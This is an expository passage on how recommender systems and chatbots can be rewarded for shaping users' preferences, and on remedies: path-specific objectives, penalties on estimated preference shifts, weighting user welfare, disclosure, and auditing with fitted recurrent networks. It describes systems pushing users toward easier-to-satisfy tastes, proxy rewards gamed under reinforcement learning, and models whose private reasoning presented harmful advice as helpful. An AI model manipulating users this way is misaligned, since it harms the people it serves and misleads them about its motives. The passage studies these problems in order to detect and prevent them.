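Even with short horizons, a system may change people without being rewarded for it, and selection among versions can reward it for doing so. To deal with selection, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which keeps moving each system to a different group of users, so that the benefit of changing one group goes to whichever system comes next. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma nearly to the level without selection, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping didn't work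 well in the simulated recommender.

A company could more easily shorten its tests, but a short test may miss harm that builds up slowly. A safer approach would be to keep measuring users for months and use the results only to reject harmful versions, not to choose the most profitable one. Even this would create some selection pressure, because a version whose harm the measurements miss would pass.

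### Blocking the path through the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep the long horizon but stop the system from earning anything by changing the user. The designer first marks part of the situation as delicate, meaning that it is hard to say what it should be and easy to do harm by influencing it on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example. Let $Z_a$ be the delicate state that follows the system's action $a$, and $Z_{\bar a}$ the state that would have followed a default action $\bar a$. An ordinary system picks the action with the highest expected return $R(a, Z_a)$. The path-specific objective replaces this with

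$$\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(a,\ Z_{\bar a})\big].$$

The action still affects the return in every other way, but the calculation treats the user as though the system had taken the default action.

In a made-up example, a news app picks a headline for the first of two sessions. A calm headline gets 5 clicks in the first session and 5 in the second. An alarming headline gets 4 clicks in the first session but starts a habit of checking the news, so the second session brings 10. The user's habit is the delicate state, and the calm headline is the default.

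| First headline | Clicks in session 1 | Clicks in session 2 | Ordinary total | Total with the path blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Alarming, 4 clicks | 4 | 10 | 14 | 9 |
| Alarming, 6 clicks | 6 | 10 | 16 | 11 |

If the alarming headline gets 4 clicks in the first session, an ordinary system shows it, giving up one click now to gain five later. With the path blocked, the same headline is worth only 9 clicks, so the system shows the calm one. The block removes the incentive to give up clicks now for more later. But if the alarming headline gets 6 clicks in the first session, the system shows it even with the path blocked, and the user develops the same habit as a side effect.

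The system may also take advantage of a habit it didn't try to create. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. If the person's position is marked as delicate, the agent takes the long way round. But if it pushes the person in by accident, through an occasional random action, it then takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable. In the news app, the same flexibility would mean serving more alarming headlines to people who had already acquired the habit.

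The method therefore makes a system safe only if side effects on the delicate state are unlikely to do harm, a condition called stability. The method was tested in Krueger's simulated recommender, where this condition fails because simulated users always grow more interested in whatever they see. Blocking the path slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' tastes, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

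In LOLA, a block on the learner's update would delete the shaping term and leave the naive and forecast terms. In the original bonus example, both sides would lose what they had gained from shaping. The method doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, so a designer who wanted a tutor to teach would have to leave the pupil's knowledge out of the delicate state. The designer might also include the pupil's political views in that state, but some lessons change both knowledge and political views.

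The designer also has to know what the user would have been like after the default action. Beyond a single step, even a perfect randomised experiment can't measure the path-specific objective without further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating the user under a trusted policy, using a rule for how her state normally changes, or assuming her state stays as it is now. A bad estimate makes the system pursue the wrong objective, but it gives the system no reason to change the user, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on what the system does.

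### Penalising estimated shifts

A penalty gives the system a reason to avoid changing people, which a blocked path does not. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, fitted a neural network to records of what users saw and chose, and used it to estimate how their preferences would change under a new recommender. Write $x_t$ for the features of the item a user chooses and $w_t$ for her present preferences, so that her engagement is $x_t^{T} w_t$. Their recommender maximises the sum over time of

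$$x_t^{T} w_t \;+\; \nu_1\, x_t^{T} w_0 \;+\; \nu_2\, x_t^{T} w_t^{\text{nat}}.$$

$w_0$ stands for her initial preferences, and $w_t^{\text{nat}}$ for the preferences she would have now if she had seen random recommendations. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much these two sets of preferences count. If an item is worth 1 by her present preferences but −1 by each of the other two, it earns the recommender −1 when all the weights are equal.

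They tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. Long-horizon training without the penalty pushed almost everyone towards the same tastes, which were easier to satisfy. A recommender that looked only one step ahead did the same to a lesser degree. The table gives the total engagement over a simulated user's history, judged in each of the three ways.

| Recommender | By present preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
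|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

With a long horizon, the penalty reduced engagement, as measured by users' present preferences, by about 30%, but people got items that they would also have liked at the start. A company paid by the click would lose revenue, and the method gives it no reason to accept that loss.

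For these figures, Carroll and colleagues trained and judged the recommenders with direct access to the simulated users. A real company would have only the fitted model. When they trained the long-horizon recommenders on that model, it still ranked the one with the penalty higher. But for the one without the penalty, it estimated the sum of the three measures at 7.17, when the true sum was 3.36. The estimate was therefore least accurate for the most harmful recommender, where an evaluator would most need accuracy. The simulation also favoured the method by assuming a known rule linking preferences to choices, whereas several combinations of taste, belief and habit could explain a real person's clicks.

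Random recommendations are only a rough baseline for having no recommender, because a person who saw only random videos might lose interest in things she would have found by herself. The penalty also applies to welcome changes. A tutor loses reward for teaching a pupil to love chess if she would never have come to love it under random lessons. If initial preferences are weighted heavily enough, a system might even try to stop people from changing for good reasons of their own.

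### Giving weight to the user's return

None of these remedies asks whether the person is better off. A designer could instead add the user's return to the system's objective, with some weight $\lambda$:

$$V_a + \lambda V_h.$$

A small weight may change nothing. Take the version of the bonus example with annoying notifications, in which a fully adapted person loses exactly what the AI gains, $x - x^2/2$ for a bonus of $x$. If the AI looks far enough ahead to count her full response, the combined objective is

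$$(1-\lambda)\left(x - \frac{x^2}{2}\right).$$

For any $\lambda$ below 1, the best bonus is still 1, and she still loses 0.5. A company could truthfully advertise that its system gives her interests 90% as much weight as its own without making her any better off. Too much weight on the user's return can cause a different problem, as ShapeLLM showed, because a shaper that always cooperates gives the learner a reason to exploit it.

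A company doesn't observe the user's return, so it has to use stand-ins. Zhu and colleagues show how these can go wrong. In simulated conversations, rewarding the chatbot only when users agreed with it produced 95% of the gain in predicted return visits that their combined reward did, but users also wrote shorter messages and disclosed less. They mentioned distress less often, which could look like an improvement if nobody noticed that they were saying less about everything. Rewarding longer messages made users write more, but much of it was about their distress.

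They combined 26 signals, including signs of insight and positive feeling, into one reward with hand-chosen weights. This avoided both failures when they used the reward to choose among a few candidate replies. When they used it for full reinforcement learning, the chatbot's replies grew from 116 to 253 words and users disengaged more often. A set of proxy signals that works under weak optimization can therefore fail under stronger optimization. The live test showed more return visits and better conversations by the team's measures, but it didn't show better health because it didn't measure depression symptoms, which the team considered impractical at that scale.

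### Making the influence visible

A company could tell people what its system is rewarded for, over what period, and what it has learned about them. Users could then discount its advice, change their settings or leave. The drawback for the company is that clicks become less reliable evidence of what people like, as in Cen and colleagues' music experiment.

Disclosure doesn't help users if it comes too late, as distrust did for the trivia teams, or if they can't act on it. Someone who depends on a chatbot for support may find it hard to leave, even if the company explains the reward clearly. Users could in theory protect themselves with a learning rule that limits what a shaper can gain, but few people could follow such a rule through a year of using an app.

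A company's disclosure should describe how the system was trained and its measured effects on users, which outsiders can check, rather than rely on the system's explanation of its own behavior. Williams and colleagues let their trained models write private reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the facts the models had been given, even though the advice came from training on ratings.

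### Auditing a record of rewards and choices

An auditor may have only a record of what users did and what they got in return. In *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), George, Iyer and colleagues propose fitting a small recurrent network to such records. The network has four hidden units, few enough for researchers to examine how it works, and this size performed best in all 25 rounds of cross-validation.

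To audit a user, they feed the fitted network the same event repeatedly, such as choosing one option and getting no reward. The network's preference usually settles at a value, called a fixed point, which describes where the person's preference would end up if that experience continued. They propose comparing each user's fixed point with those of people no one has steered, and treating an unusual drift as evidence that someone has designed the rewards to steer that user.

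They tried this on a two-option choice task and a self-control task, like those Dezfouli and colleagues used. In the choice task, the fixed point for an unrewarded choice moved from −0.24 without steering to +1.11 with it ($p < 0.001$). If these numbers are log-odds, the probability rose from 44% to 75%. In the self-control task, the fixed point for holding back moved from −2.81 to +1.32 ($p = 0.013$), and the one for responding split into several unstable points ($p = 0.007$).

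The work has two abstracts, which describe the result differently. According to one, steering reshapes the "entire attractor landscape" of people's decisions. In the other, George and colleagues report that it changes only specific parts. In the choice task, for example, the fixed points after a reward showed no significant change ($p = 0.396$). The figures for that task fit the narrower claim better. An auditor could check almost any fixed point if they all shifted, but if only some do, checking the wrong ones would miss the steering.

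Neither abstract gives the number of participants, so it is hard to tell how precise these estimates are. George and colleagues also say they can predict who is susceptible before any steering begins, because susceptibility has a correlation of −0.60 with people's starting fixed points. If they measured susceptibility as the change from that starting point, some of the correlation would appear even without a real effect, because a starting value that is too low by chance makes the later change look larger.

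This is early work, and the abstract's description of the method as "deployable" seems premature. In a laboratory task, the researcher knows every reward and there are only two responses. On a real platform, an auditor would have to decide what counts as a reward and find comparable people whom the platform had not steered. The auditor also couldn't identify the cause from drift alone, since a new job or an honest improvement to the app could change someone's choices too. The method might still help pick out cases to investigate.

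An auditor who can query the system can run a more direct test. Williams and colleagues compared a model's replies to two users who had the same problem but different character traits, and the model gave the harmful advice to only one of them. To test for shaping, the auditor would instead vary how simulated users change over time. For example, one user might form habits and the other not, though both have behaved the same way so far. If the system treats them differently, it is responding to something other than their behaviour. The test can work only if the system has some cue to tell the two apart, such as what they say about themselves.

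### A checklist for an evaluator

| Question | What to find out | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system observe? | Whether it has a user's history, a memory of earlier sessions, or signs of who is easily influenced | A user's way of writing can reveal her type even if the system keeps no profile |
| Over what horizon is it rewarded? | The period covered by the training reward, and the period over which the company compares versions | Selection over a month can reward shaping even if training rewards single replies |
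| Which user variable moves? | Whether behaviour, beliefs or preferences change, using measurements that play no part in training | A fall in reported distress may mean only that people say less |
| Against what baseline? | What would have happened with no system, an older version, random recommendations or a human in its place | An older version may have already changed the users in the comparison group |

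Ash takes the conversation so far as input. Its training reward covers the next several days, and the live test ran for three weeks. The test measured return visits and what people said to the chatbot, and several of these measures were also part of the reward. It compared Ash with its previous version, so it doesn't show whether users would have been better off with a different kind of help, or with none.
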